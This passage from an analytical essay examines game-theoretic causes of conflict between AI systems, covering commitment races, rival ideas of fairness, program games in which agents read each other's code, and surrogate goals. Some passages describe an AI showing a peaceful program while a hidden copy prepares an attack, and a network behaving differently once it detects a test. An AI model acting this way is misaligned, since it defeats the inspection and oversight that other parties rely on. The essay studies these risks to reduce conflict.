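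The risk of a clash depends on how long verification takes compared with the time between the two commitments. Suppose each side will be ready to commit at a random moment during a ten-day period and needs one day to verify what the other has done. They will clash 19% of the time. Each then gets about 42% of the resource on average, slightly more than the 40% it would get by letting the other go first. But each can improve its chances by being ready sooner. If both speed up so that the ten-day period shrinks to two days, they will clash 75% of the time. Each would then get more by letting the other go first, but would still prefer that the other side be the one to wait.

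An agent can gain the advantage of committing first without acting earlier, if another agent predicts its commitment and adapts to it in advance. A stubborn agent that is easy to predict can therefore win against one that is good at predicting.

Early commitments also rest on less knowledge. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that an AI system under pressure to commit may not have thought of some possibilities at all. For example, it might not know that some of its future counterparts will have a different attitude to fairness.

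### Withdrawing when demands clash

A could guard against conflict by demanding 60% but promising to settle for 40% if B has also locked in 60%, but B's best response is to lock in 60% without making the same promise. B then gets 60% at no risk, because A will always back down.

If both sides make the promise, they can both withdraw and split the resource evenly. But each would get 60% if it alone left the promise out. If both leave it out, they fight. The choice between including and omitting the promise is therefore another game of Chicken, with the same payoffs as the choice between holding back and locking in.

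A could avoid this by promising to withdraw only if B had made the same promise. B would then gain nothing by omitting it, since that would lead to a fight. But A would have to be able to check the terms of B's commitment, as players can in a program game, where each submits a program that can read the others.

### Whether careful agents would race

Some researchers expect sufficiently capable agents to avoid the race. One proposal is for an agent to be updateless, meaning it follows the plan that looked best from its original point of view, even if it later learns something that makes a different action look better.

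Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Alice faces an opponent who moves first but can predict what she will do. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash. If she plans to swerve whenever the opponent dares, the opponent will dare and she will get −1. If she is updateless and plans to dare whatever happens, the opponent will foresee that committing first would not make her give in, and will swerve, so she will get 0.

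But this plan works only if the opponent responds to it. Suppose that with probability c the opponent is "crazy" and dares whatever Alice plans. Always daring then gives Alice an average payoff of −10c, and swerving when the opponent dares gives her −1, so she should plan to swerve if c is above 1/10.

Suppose also that Alice had never thought of crazy opponents when she made her plan, and the possibility occurs to her only when she sees her opponent dare. If she sticks to her plan, she may crash into someone who was never going to swerve. If she revises it and decides that she should have given a crazy opponent a probability of 1/2, she will swerve. An ordinary opponent could predict this and dare just to put the idea into her head.

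Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot, in general, both follow the plan it now thinks it should have made and be safe from this kind of manipulation. They would accept some exploitation, since the alternative is to ignore important discoveries. They also warn that updatelessness could intensify the race. An agent known to be updateless has an advantage over one that is not, so early AI systems may rush to adopt some version of it.

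An agent could also avoid predicting its opponent until it has made its own commitment, as a driver might wear a blindfold to avoid seeing the other driver throw away the steering wheel. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* relied on this argument (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). But if both agents follow the advice, both commit without knowing what the other demands, which is how the two AI systems each locked in a demand for 60%. In April 2025 the post's author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but wrote that the proposed solution might still stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

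*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) argues that smart agents probably won't make threats or join commitment races, because such agents will respond to threats in a way that makes threatening unprofitable. One critic replied that the threatener and the target face the same choice. The target would like a reputation for refusing whatever happens, so that nobody threatens it, but the threatener would also like a reputation for threatening whatever happens, so that targets give in. Targets might be able to cooperate against threateners, which would favour peace, but the critic thought other asymmetries could favour the threateners.

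The critics have shown that the optimistic case depends on superintelligent agents settling on compatible policies, but not that these agents would fail to do so. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* reports no convincing argument that most superintelligences will converge on beliefs or ideas of fairness that would make their policies compatible. The danger also begins before superintelligence, because humans or early AI systems could make commitments that bind more capable successors.

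For this reason, Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that developers cannot safely leave the problem to their AI systems, even if each system faithfully serves its developer. Developers could agree to build separate but compatible systems, or they could build a single system together. Torges thinks the joint system seems better for the world, but that developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones.

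### Two ideas of a fair split

Even if both sides sincerely try to avoid a race by demanding only what is fair, they may disagree about what is fair.

Suppose A and B can cooperate on a project, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. A can get any payoff up to 0.5 while B gets 1. Beyond that, each extra 0.1 for A lowers B's payoff by 0.2, until A gets 1 and B gets 0.

John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with no deal. When A gets x and x is at least 0.5, B gets 2 − 2x, so the product is x(2 − 2x). The product is largest at x = 0.5, where A gets 0.5 and B gets 1.

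Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each side the same fraction of the most it could get from any deal. Here each side could get at most 1, so their payoffs should be equal. Setting x = 2 − 2x gives each side 2/3.

Both solutions treat the parties impartially, and neither can be changed to help one party without hurting the other. B can defend Nash's solution by pointing out that (0.5, 1) would obviously be right if A could never get more than 0.5, since each side would then get the most it could. B can add that making other deals available shouldn't change this if the parties don't choose them. A can reply that those deals matter because they show how much A is giving up.

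If A insists on 2/3 and B insists on 1, they reach no deal, because B can get at most 2/3 when A gets 2/3. Both end up with nothing, although neither asked for more than it would get under a respected theory of fairness.

This kind of disagreement requires some asymmetry between the parties. In a symmetric game, every impartial rule treats the two sides alike, for example by tossing a fair coin between their favourite outcomes. AI systems with different resources and goals will rarely face a symmetric game.

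### Learning agents with different norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested whether this problem arises between separately trained AI systems. They used small learning agents that predate today's language-model agents, and gave each one full knowledge of the other's payoffs.

In one of the games, two agents repeatedly choose between two concerts. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. An agent that wants the largest total should choose Bach, and one that cares most about the worse-off player should choose Stravinsky. If they let a shared coin toss decide, they get 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

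Stastny and colleagues compared agents trained together with agents trained separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins, separately trained agents usually cooperated, because there was only one obvious way to do so. In the concert game and an asymmetric version of the coin game, separately trained agents did somewhat worse than agents trained together even when both aimed at the same idea of joint welfare, and much worse when their ideas of it differed.

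The coin game also led to punishment. The agents could earn the largest combined reward by always collecting certain coins together, but this benefited one agent more. An agent that cared about equality would sometimes take a coin for itself to make up the difference. The other agent could mistake this for cheating and retaliate.

The researchers then built agents that each had a list of acceptable ideas of joint welfare. When an agent detected that the other was following a different idea, it switched to another on its list instead of punishing the other agent. In the concert game, coordination failed only if the two lists had nothing in common.

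But flexible agents were easier to exploit. An agent that accepted both equality and the largest total always ended up with equality if its opponent accepted nothing else. A developer whose system did better under the largest total would therefore have a reason to make it accept fewer rules, and if both developers did this, their systems might no longer have an acceptable rule in common. The experiments show that independent training can produce incompatible norms, but not how often this would happen with modern systems, which can discuss their differences.

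### Careful commitments

Clifton's agenda suggests a less dangerous way to make a threat. A party commits to fight only if the other side refuses a particular split, rather than committing to fight unless the other side gives up the whole prize. If both parties make this commitment with the same split, they don't fight.

A careful commitment, unlike a promise to withdraw, doesn't reward the other side for being stubborn. In the Chicken game, suppose A commits to daring unless B agrees to a coin toss for the better outcome. B gets 3 on average by agreeing and −9 by daring.

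The split has to be better for both sides than the game they would otherwise play. Clifton suggests using the random equilibrium to estimate what each side could expect from that game, which in this case is 2.67. The best deals give the two sides a total of 6, so A's average payoff could be anything from 2.67 to 3.33. The two sides would then use a rule such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to choose within this range. Because the game is symmetric, both rules give each side 3.

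Clifton acknowledges that this mechanism is brittle. It depends on one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, which fails if the parties use different rules or make slightly different estimates of the payoffs. If A and B each commit to a deal worth 3.2 to themselves, their demands add up to 6.4 and they crash. They could instead commit to a longer procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, which would leave room to correct small differences, but the procedures they commit to would have to be compatible.

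The estimate of 2.67 is also questionable. If a party thinks the chance that the other will dare is below one in seven, it expects more than 3 from daring, so it has no reason to make a careful commitment first. If the other side has already locked in a demand for everything, a careful commitment leads to war just as an ordinary one would. Careful commitments are most useful to parties that have not yet entered the race and are unsure who would win it.

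### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. He wanted a way to deal with agents that have different ideas of fairness without encouraging them to exaggerate.

Suppose two agents, A and B, get 8 each if they cannot agree. A thinks that payoffs of (12, 12) are fair, and B thinks that (11, 13) is fair. If A accepted (11, 13), other agents would learn to claim that they deserved more. But A can safely accept (10, 11), because B then gets 11 instead of the 12 it would have got by accepting A's idea of fairness. B can safely accept it too, because A gets 10 instead of the 11 it would have got by accepting B's idea. Both agents do better than 8.

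A commenter suggested giving each side what the other thinks it deserves, which would be (11, 12). This is better for both sides than (10, 11), but each side's payoff depends only on the other's view. B would lose nothing by claiming that A deserved less, and might use this as a threat. Some waste therefore seems necessary to discourage dishonest claims. *Cooperative Oracles* develops a formal version of Yudkowsky's approach in which each player has a set of outcomes that it doesn't regard as exploitation.

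Yudkowsky later put a similar idea into a work of fiction, as a rule for refusing unfair offers at random. Samin presents it as an answer to threats in general. Suppose a proposer offers to divide 12 coins, and the responder can accept or leave both with nothing. The responder thinks 6 each is fair. If the proposer keeps 7, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, so that the proposer gets slightly less than 6 on average. The responder treats larger demands in the same way, with a slightly larger penalty each time. For example:

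| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 85% | 5.95 | 4.25 |
| 8 | 73% | 5.84 | 2.92 |
| 9 | 64% | 5.76 | 1.92 |

A proposer that knows the rule gains nothing by asking for more than 6. If it honestly believes it deserves 7, the two sides still reach a deal 85% of the time, whereas a responder that refused every unfair offer would never reach one. The rule can't be much more lenient, because a noticeably higher chance of acceptance would make unfair offers profitable.

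The rule is harder to apply when the proposer can try again. Suppose two sides are dividing 10 coins, and the responder will accept only an even split after refusing an unfair offer. A proposer that first asks for 9 gets them a little more than half the time and can otherwise fall back on 5, so it averages about 7. Samin proposes refusing and making counteroffers until the other side has made its final offer, and only then applying the rule. But a party may improve its offer because it has learned something new, and the responder may not be able to tell this from a tactic.

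The responder also needs to know the other side's payoffs and have some idea of what is fair. Yudkowsky's original post assumed a "magical" solution to the question of fairness. The rule also does not yet follow from a formal theory of rational choice. One participant in the discussion of Samin's post recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem.

The greatest difficulty is how much a player can lose by refusing. In the coin example, the responder gives up only the 5 coins it was offered. In the Chicken game, suppose that B has committed to daring and A thinks 3 each is fair. To keep B's average below 3, A has to dare with a probability slightly above 1/7. At exactly 1/7, B gets an average of 5 × 6/7 − 9 × 1/7 = 3. A gets an average of 1 × 6/7 − 9 × 1/7, or about −0.43, but would get 1 by always swerving.

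If B foresees this, it has no reason to lock in its demand, and A loses nothing. If B has already committed, or sincerely believes that it deserves 5, the rule leads to a crash about 14% of the time. A worse crash would need a smaller chance of refusal. If each side lost 93 instead of 9, just over 2% would be enough, but that is still a serious risk if the crash is a war between powerful AI systems. Safe Pareto improvements can reduce the damage from such a clash without requiring the parties to agree on a fair split.

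## Agents that can inspect each other's programs

Two sides can each promise to withdraw only if the other has made the same promise, but this works only when each can check what the other has promised. People can rarely do this, but a computer program can read another program before it acts. AI systems that can do this might avoid both of Fearon's main causes of war. An AI that could prove how strong it is would not need others to take its word for it, and one that could prove what it will do later could make credible promises where a rising state cannot.

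### Programs that read programs

In a program game, each player submits a program to play on its behalf. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses an action. In the setup of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a program that never finishes running can count as defecting.

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this changes the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the earlier arms race, each side gets −1 if both disarm and −2 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Suppose each player submits a program, often called CliqueBot, that disarms if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise arms. Both programs then disarm, and each player gets −1. If one player submits a different program instead, CliqueBot arms, so that player gets −2 if its program arms and −3 if it disarms. Neither player can gain by switching,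 so both submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium.

Unlike in the ordinary game, a player here cannot arm without affecting what the other does, because any change to the player's code also changes the other program's action.

But CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that if someone from a different community writes a slightly different version, the two will defect against each other. Two AI developers who had never consulted each other would be very unlikely to write identical code.

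### Simulation and proof

A program could instead simulate the other program and copy what it does. If both programs did only this, they would never finish, because each would simulate the other simulating it. Oesterheld proposed a program in 2019 that avoids this problem. With a small probability ε, it disarms without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the result. If ε is 0.1, two such programs run nine simulations on average before one disarms without simulating the other. Each program that was waiting on a simulation then copies that result, so both players disarm.

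Only the opponent's behavior matters, not how its code is written. A program that always arms will exploit this program a tenth of the time, but its average payoff is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, which is worse than the −1 it could get by disarming. In this game, arming has a lower average payoff than disarming as long as ε is below one half.

The method can fail with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process may never end. Simulating one opponent at random doesn't always work either, because a program that detects a defection may be unable to determine whether the opponent defected unprovoked or was punishing the third player. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds of simulation they run. A simulated program can't detect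 that it is in a simulation. If it could, it might disarm in every simulation and arm in the real game.

Other programs rely on proofs, an approach that goes back to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). One such program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), disarms only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will disarm against it. Since its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

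Two copies of DupocBot will both disarm if they search through long enough proofs, even though each disarms only if it can prove that the other will. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both copies disarm. If S has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and disarm, which makes S true. The proof system can establish this, so a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that it can prove S. Both copies then find a proof of S and disarm.

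*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) showed that some programs defect against each other when one would expect them to cooperate, and others cooperate when one would expect them to defect. For example, suppose a program disarms unless it can prove that its opponent will arm. Two copies of this program both arm, because the same circular reasoning lets each prove that the other will, even though the program sounds more trusting than DupocBot.

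Critch and colleagues left open what happens when this program meets DupocBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that DupocBot arms and the other program disarms. Each program is the other with arming and disarming swapped, so they must take opposite actions. DupocBot never disarms against an opponent that arms, so it must be the one that arms.

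### Many equilibria and no way to choose

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, one of the folk theorems that allow so many outcomes in Chicken. Programs can support a set of payoffs in equilibrium if and only if the players could produce those payoffs by some choice of strategies and each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. The programs follow an agreed plan if they recognise each other, and otherwise they punish.

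In the arms race, each side can secure −2 by arming, so mutual disarmament meets both conditions. Mutual arming also meets them, as does an arrangement in which B always disarms and A arms half the time. On average, that arrangement gives A −0.5 and B −2, so B does no better than under mutual arming. The theorem therefore shows that peace is possible, but not that the players will choose it or how they will share the benefits.

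Duclaux and colleagues studied how players might come to choose an equilibrium. They simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds became more common. Every run ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. This is encouraging, but the Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, which both players like equally.

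In a bargaining game, the players prefer different agreements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. The first principal gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, the second gets 1 from slot 1 and 3 from slot 2, and each gets 1 from slot 3. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

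Suppose each principal can submit either a stubborn program, which always chooses that principal's favourite slot, or a flexible one, which gives in only if it sees that the other program is stubborn. A stubborn program gets 3 against a flexible one and 0 against another stubborn one. A flexible program gets 1 against a stubborn one and 0 against another flexible one, because neither gives in. A principal who thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the other program is flexible should submit a stubborn one. If both principals think so, both submit stubborn programs and they never meet, even though each program can read the other perfectly.

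This example is another game of Chicken, played by programs instead of drivers. DiGiovanni and colleagues use it to introduce renegotiation programs, which search for a better outcome when the original programs clash.

### Proving what a war would cost

Programs that can prove facts about their owners could also deal with private information. In the earlier demand example, A did not know whether war would cost B 0.05 or 0.3. Suppose that a low-cost B can now prove its cost. A then demands 0.55, and B accepts. If B offers no proof, A concludes that B has high costs and demands 0.8, which B also accepts, so there is no war. (A low-cost B gets 0.45 with or without the proof, so A may have to leave it slightly more to make the proof worth providing.)

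The same argument works with many types. The toughest type proves how tough it is, so that its opponent will not underestimate it. The next toughest is then the toughest of those still silent, so it has the same reason to speak, and so on, in a process economists call unravelling.

Letting sides prove their strength can prevent wars that a mediator cannot. In the earlier example with strong and weak sides, if war cost each side 0.1, two strong sides had to fight every time to stop weak sides from bluffing. If strong sides can prove their strength, weak sides cannot bluff, so no one needs to fight. Equal sides can split the prize evenly, and a strong side can get 0.7 against a weak one. Fey and Ramsay's condition on the costs of war no longer applies, because it assumes that each party can pretend to be another type.

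But being able to provide proof may leave B worse off. Suppose B has low costs with probability 0.7. Without proof, A makes the safe demand of 0.55 and both types of B get 0.45. If a low-cost B can prove its cost, a high-cost B reveals its type by staying silent and gets only 0.2. B's average payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.375, even though A's safe demand would already have avoided war. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a general class of games, where a party that can disclose evidence may be worse off in some equilibria than if it could not.

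### When the proof exposes a weakness

Proving one's costs or strength may also reveal information that could help the opponent win a war. Suppose that inspectors confirming B's low costs would also find a flaw in its defences, and that knowing about the flaw would raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. After the inspection, a low-cost B could expect only 1 − 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.15 from war, so A could demand 0.85. Without the inspection, B could expect 0.45 from war, so it refuses. A therefore remains uncertain about B's costs and, if it thinks there is a 0.6 probability that they are low, again risks war by demanding 0.8.

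*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a similar case. A country has either a strong or a weak army, and a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would not attack the weak point on a guess, because the loss from a wrong guess would exceed the gain from a right one. But an inspection of the army would reveal the location. If the rival considers a strong army sufficiently unlikely, a strong country ends up at war in the only equilibrium, even though it could have proved its strength.

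Their solution is conditional disclosure, in which B's program reveals the information only if A's program is already bound to use it in an agreed way. In the example, A could commit to demanding only 0.5 from a B that proves it has low costs, and to never exploiting the flaw. A low-cost B would then get 0.5 instead of 0.45. A would average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, compared with 0.56 from the risky demand. A high-cost B would still get 0.2, so neither side would be worse off.

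In the general version, each party's program determines what to disclose and how to act based on the other programs. If one party submits an unexpected program, the others punish that party and withhold their information from it, because the punishment may work only while it is uncertain. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games, showing that the programs can support any feasible payoffs as long as every type of every party expects at least what it could secure against such punishment. These payoffs include every efficient outcome, so some equilibrium always avoids a costly war.

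The theorem depends on several strong assumptions:

- Each party can bind itself to a program, and the others can read it.
- A party can withhold information but cannot fake it.
- All parties start with the same probabilities for each type.
- They share a source of random numbers that they all trust.
- Their programs all aim at the same outcome.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current institution or AI system can make itself this transparent or bind itself this well. The last assumption also leaves the parties with the problem of choosing among many equilibria.

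Like CliqueBot, the programs in the theorem recognise only exact copies of themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore built a version that uses simulation and cooperates with any program that discloses its information and keeps to the plan. This version is slightly open to exploitation because, like Oesterheld's program, it sometimes cooperates without checking. If it does so 1% of the time, then by their formula cheating can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

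A party that shows its source code may give away its secrets before the other side has agreed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private information in a separate module. Alternatively, the AIs could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other in full and report only what their programs had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it. Unlike a mediator, the box doesn't have to make any judgements, but both sides still have to trust whoever built it.

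### Merging goals

Some people expect advanced AIs to go much further. The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested that two AIs could merge their goals by building a successor that pursued a weighted combination of them, then handing over their resources to it. If the AIs could state their goals precisely, they could choose the weights using a formal rule such as Nash's bargaining solution. On this view, AIs could also verify each other's promises so easily that agreements would rarely fail.

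A merger would solve the problem of shifting power. In the earlier two-period example, the declining side could not rely on the rising side to honour a deal once it was stronger. If both sides had handed everything to a successor built to carry out the deal, no separate rising side would be left to gain by breaking it.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls this a "value handshake" and accepts that it might work, as might letting a counterpart inspect copies of oneself. But the essay, part of Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's 2022 series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, also gives several reasons why AIs might fight anyway.

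Early AIs may be opaque to each other and need time to design more transparent successors. An AI that spent this time on transparency could fall dangerously far behind one that spent it on weapons. AIs may also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or build reliable successors. During that period, they may be little better than humans at proving their strength or keeping their promises.

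Even very advanced AIs might be limited in what they can learn by inspecting each other. A complex civilisation's willingness to fight could depend on so many things that its rivals could discover it only by running simulations that need a lot of computation. They would also have to check that the civilisation had shown them its real workings.

Commitments can also be incompatible even when they are perfectly credible. For example, two AIs might each commit in advance to reject any merger that gives their own goals a weight of less than 60%. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of conditional commitments, in which AIs whose demands clash would move on to a second bargaining procedure, and then to a third if that also failed. This helps only if they adopt the hierarchy before they lock in their demands.

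Small improvements in AIs' ability to make commitments could even make matters worse. Clifton warns that AIs may then make more threats, and that the losses from carried-out threats could outweigh the benefits of more reliable promises. This claim rests on the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling, which outsiders cannot easily judge. Still, the possibility means one cannot assume that progress from today's AIs to the peaceful ones Dai imagines will be steady.

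### From code to action

A program game assumes that the code a player shows is the code that determines its actions. In an example from Clifton's agenda, two robots play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program but cannot be sure that the program controls the hand that presses the button.

An AI could also show its rival a peaceful program while a hidden copy prepared an attack from another data centre. The rival might understand every line of the program it saw and still not foresee the attack. Patell and Guest raised the same problem for promises of restraint between states.

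Suppose each player can always replace its program, whatever it is, with another that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues proved that programs that play fixed strategies can then support only the outcomes that were already equilibria without the programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would go back to arming.

Checks can be imperfect, but they need to be more reliable when the stakes are higher. Suppose B notices with probability d that A has swapped its program, and responds by arming. In the arms race, A gets −2 if B catches the swap and 0 if B does not, so A gains from cheating only if d is below one half. If being the only side to arm gave A a decisive advantage worth 9, B would need to notice the swap at least 91% of the time to deter A.

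Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments in which each program received only partial information about its opponent. The programs cooperated if they were confident enough that they were facing an opponent they would cooperate with. When they required 80% confidence, full cooperation became possible once the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but at 47% the only equilibria were mutual defection. When the programs required certainty, only complete transparency was enough. The exact figures depend on the eight programs in the experiment, but they suggest that a modest loss of transparency could end cooperation suddenly.

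Modern AI systems are particularly hard to inspect because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. AI may make proofs easier to produce. Over about two months, language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of formal mathematics that Duclaux and colleagues used, and a proof checker verified every theorem. But these theorems concern programs a few lines long, and Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains before the theory applies to large networks. Even DupocBot's search for a proof would take too long to run in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues had to work out mathematically what DupocBot would do.

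Simulation doesn't require anyone to understand the network, but the other side needs a copy to run, which it could search for weaknesses. The network might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters cheating only if the system can't tell the test from the real situation.

DiGiovanni and Clifton think neural networks could implement the program they describe if learned strategies replaced some of its fixed rules. But they doubt that separately trained agents would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. Rival developers would therefore have to cooperate to some extent before their systems could do so.

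A cryptographic tool called a zero-knowledge proof could solve part of the problem. It lets one side prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the example, B might use one to prove that its cost of war is 0.05 without exposing the flaw in its defences. B would then not need conditional disclosure, and the simple unravelling argument would apply again. But such a proof can only show that a calculation is correct for the data B supplied. If B's cost depends on what a neural network values, both sides first have to agree on how to measure it and check that B has used the right network.

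The same limit applies to actions. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular program, run on particular inputs, would choose to disarm, but not that this program controls B's weapons or that B has no others. To address this, Clifton's agenda suggests looking at physical versions of zero-knowledge proofs. Researchers proposed one in 2014 that would let an inspector confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. The inspector would still have to be in the room with the warhead, and would learn nothing about warheads hidden elsewhere.

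## Safe Pareto improvements: surrogate goals, simulated conflict and token games

AIs that can read each other's programs may still make incompatible demands, and they may never agree on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves that disagreement unresolved. In the main versions, the parties make the same demands they would have made anyway, but they arrange beforehand for a failed negotiation to do less harm.

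DiGiovanni gives a general definition of an SPI. Let p be the list of programs, or bargaining policies, that the parties would originally have used, and let f be a rule that turns any such list into a new one, f(p). Then f is an SPI if, for every p the parties are considering, each party does at least as well under f(p) as under p. The improvement is "safe" because nobody has to know or guess which p the parties would have used.

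This is stricter than requiring an improvement on average. In the earlier game of Chicken, tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives both drivers more on average than if each chose at random, but it is worse for a driver who would have won 5. An SPI must leave that driver with at least 5 and the other with at least 1, and it must also leave neither driver worse off for every other way the game could have gone.

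DiGiovanni particularly values SPIs that leave each side's demands unchanged. Raising demands would make clashes more likely, and lowering them would make the parties easier to exploit.

### Surrogate goals

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because she dreads the sphere, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless metal ball and Alice survives.

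People can't easily change their goals like this, but an AI system might be able to, or its developers could give it such a goal from the start. Suppose Target, who fears a threat, builds an AI representative with a surrogate goal. In the table, Threatener's payoff comes first, and Target's payoff is measured by Target's original goals.

| Threatener's choice | Representative gives in | Representative refuses |
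|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threat against the original goal | 1, −1 | −2, −10 |
| Threat against the surrogate goal | 1, −1 | −1.9, 0 |

The representative treats the last outcome as a loss of 10, although Target loses nothing.

Threatener gains 1 from either threat if the representative gives in. If the representative refuses, Threatener loses 1.9 by carrying out the surrogate threat, compared with 2 for the original threat, so switching can only help Threatener. If the two losses were equal, Threatener would have no reason to switch, and if the surrogate threat's loss were greater than 2, Threatener would go on threatening what Target really values.

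Suppose the representative gives in to 70% of threats of either kind. The original threat is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 to Threatener, and the surrogate threat is worth 0.13. Target's average loss falls from 3.7 to 0.7. Both sides do better, even though Target still gives up as much to threats as before.

The discount has to be small because it also makes threats more attractive. At a concession rate of 70%, an original threat is worth making only if carrying it out costs less than about 2.33. A discount of 0.1 would raise that threshold to about 2.43, and a discount of 1 would raise it to about 3.33.

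The representative also has to give in to surrogate threats as often as it would have given in to the original threat. If it reasoned that the sphere was harmless and refused 40% of surrogate threats, each would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.9 = −0.16 to Threatener, who would go back to the original threat, which is still worth 0.1. If the representative refused only 10% of the time, a surrogate threat would be worth 0.71, and many more people would make one.

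DiGiovanni calls the required property concession equivalence. For any demand, the target must be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would hurt the threatener α times as much to carry out. Normally α should be just above 1, and in the table it is 2/1.9, or about 1.05. It might need to be larger if the threatener is unsure how the target will respond to the surrogate threat and wants compensation for the risk. The target doesn't have to change its goals in general, as long as it responds to threats in this way.

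### Choosing a surrogate goal

The surrogate goal should not distract the agent from its other aims. Platinum spheres of that size are so rare that Alice can normally ignore them. She could also limit her concern to spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat, but then she would need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade, which Baumann expects to be difficult.

The surrogate goal should also be well separated from the original one. Preventing murder would be a poor surrogate for Alice, because a single death threat would target both goals. Bob might also threaten both to make the sphere and to kill her, to put more pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggests that Alice's dread should grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one instead.

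Bob has to believe that Alice has changed her goal. If he doesn't, he will threaten her life, which leaves her no worse off than before. But once she has made the change, she would prefer to keep her new goal secret, because nobody can threaten a goal they don't know about. Baumann thinks it would be easier for her to announce the change before making it. For AI systems, the threatener might be able to check the goal by faithfully simulating the target.

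Baumann also wants the change to be "threatener-neutral", meaning it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish Alice for adopting it by targeting her original goals. Neutrality is hard to maintain because costs change over time and differ between threateners. A new mining technique could make platinum spheres cheap, and some threateners may have easier access to platinum than others.

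*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines what happens when only the threatener knows these costs. Suppose that harming the original goal costs every threatener 2, but making the sphere costs half of them 1.5 and the other half 2.5. If Target still gives in 70% of the time, the second group will keep threatening the original goal. Target could choose a smaller sphere that costs everyone 0.6 less. The second group would then threaten the sphere instead, but a threat would be worth 0.43 to the first group, compared with 0.1 for a threat against the original goal. Target must therefore choose between leaving some threats aimed at the original goal and making threats more profitable.

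Surrogate goals become more complicated when several people share the original goal. For example, Alice's relatives also want her to live. If each of them adopts a different surrogate, a death threat still frightens the whole family, while a threat to make one sphere frightens only one person, so Bob may prefer the death threat.

Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to adopt another one to protect the sphere. Each new goal would have to be slightly easier to threaten than the last, and these differences would add up. Baumann thinks the agent could avoid this by committing not to change its goals again. An updateless agent might not need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of taking threats about spheres seriously.

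### Simulated conflict and renegotiation

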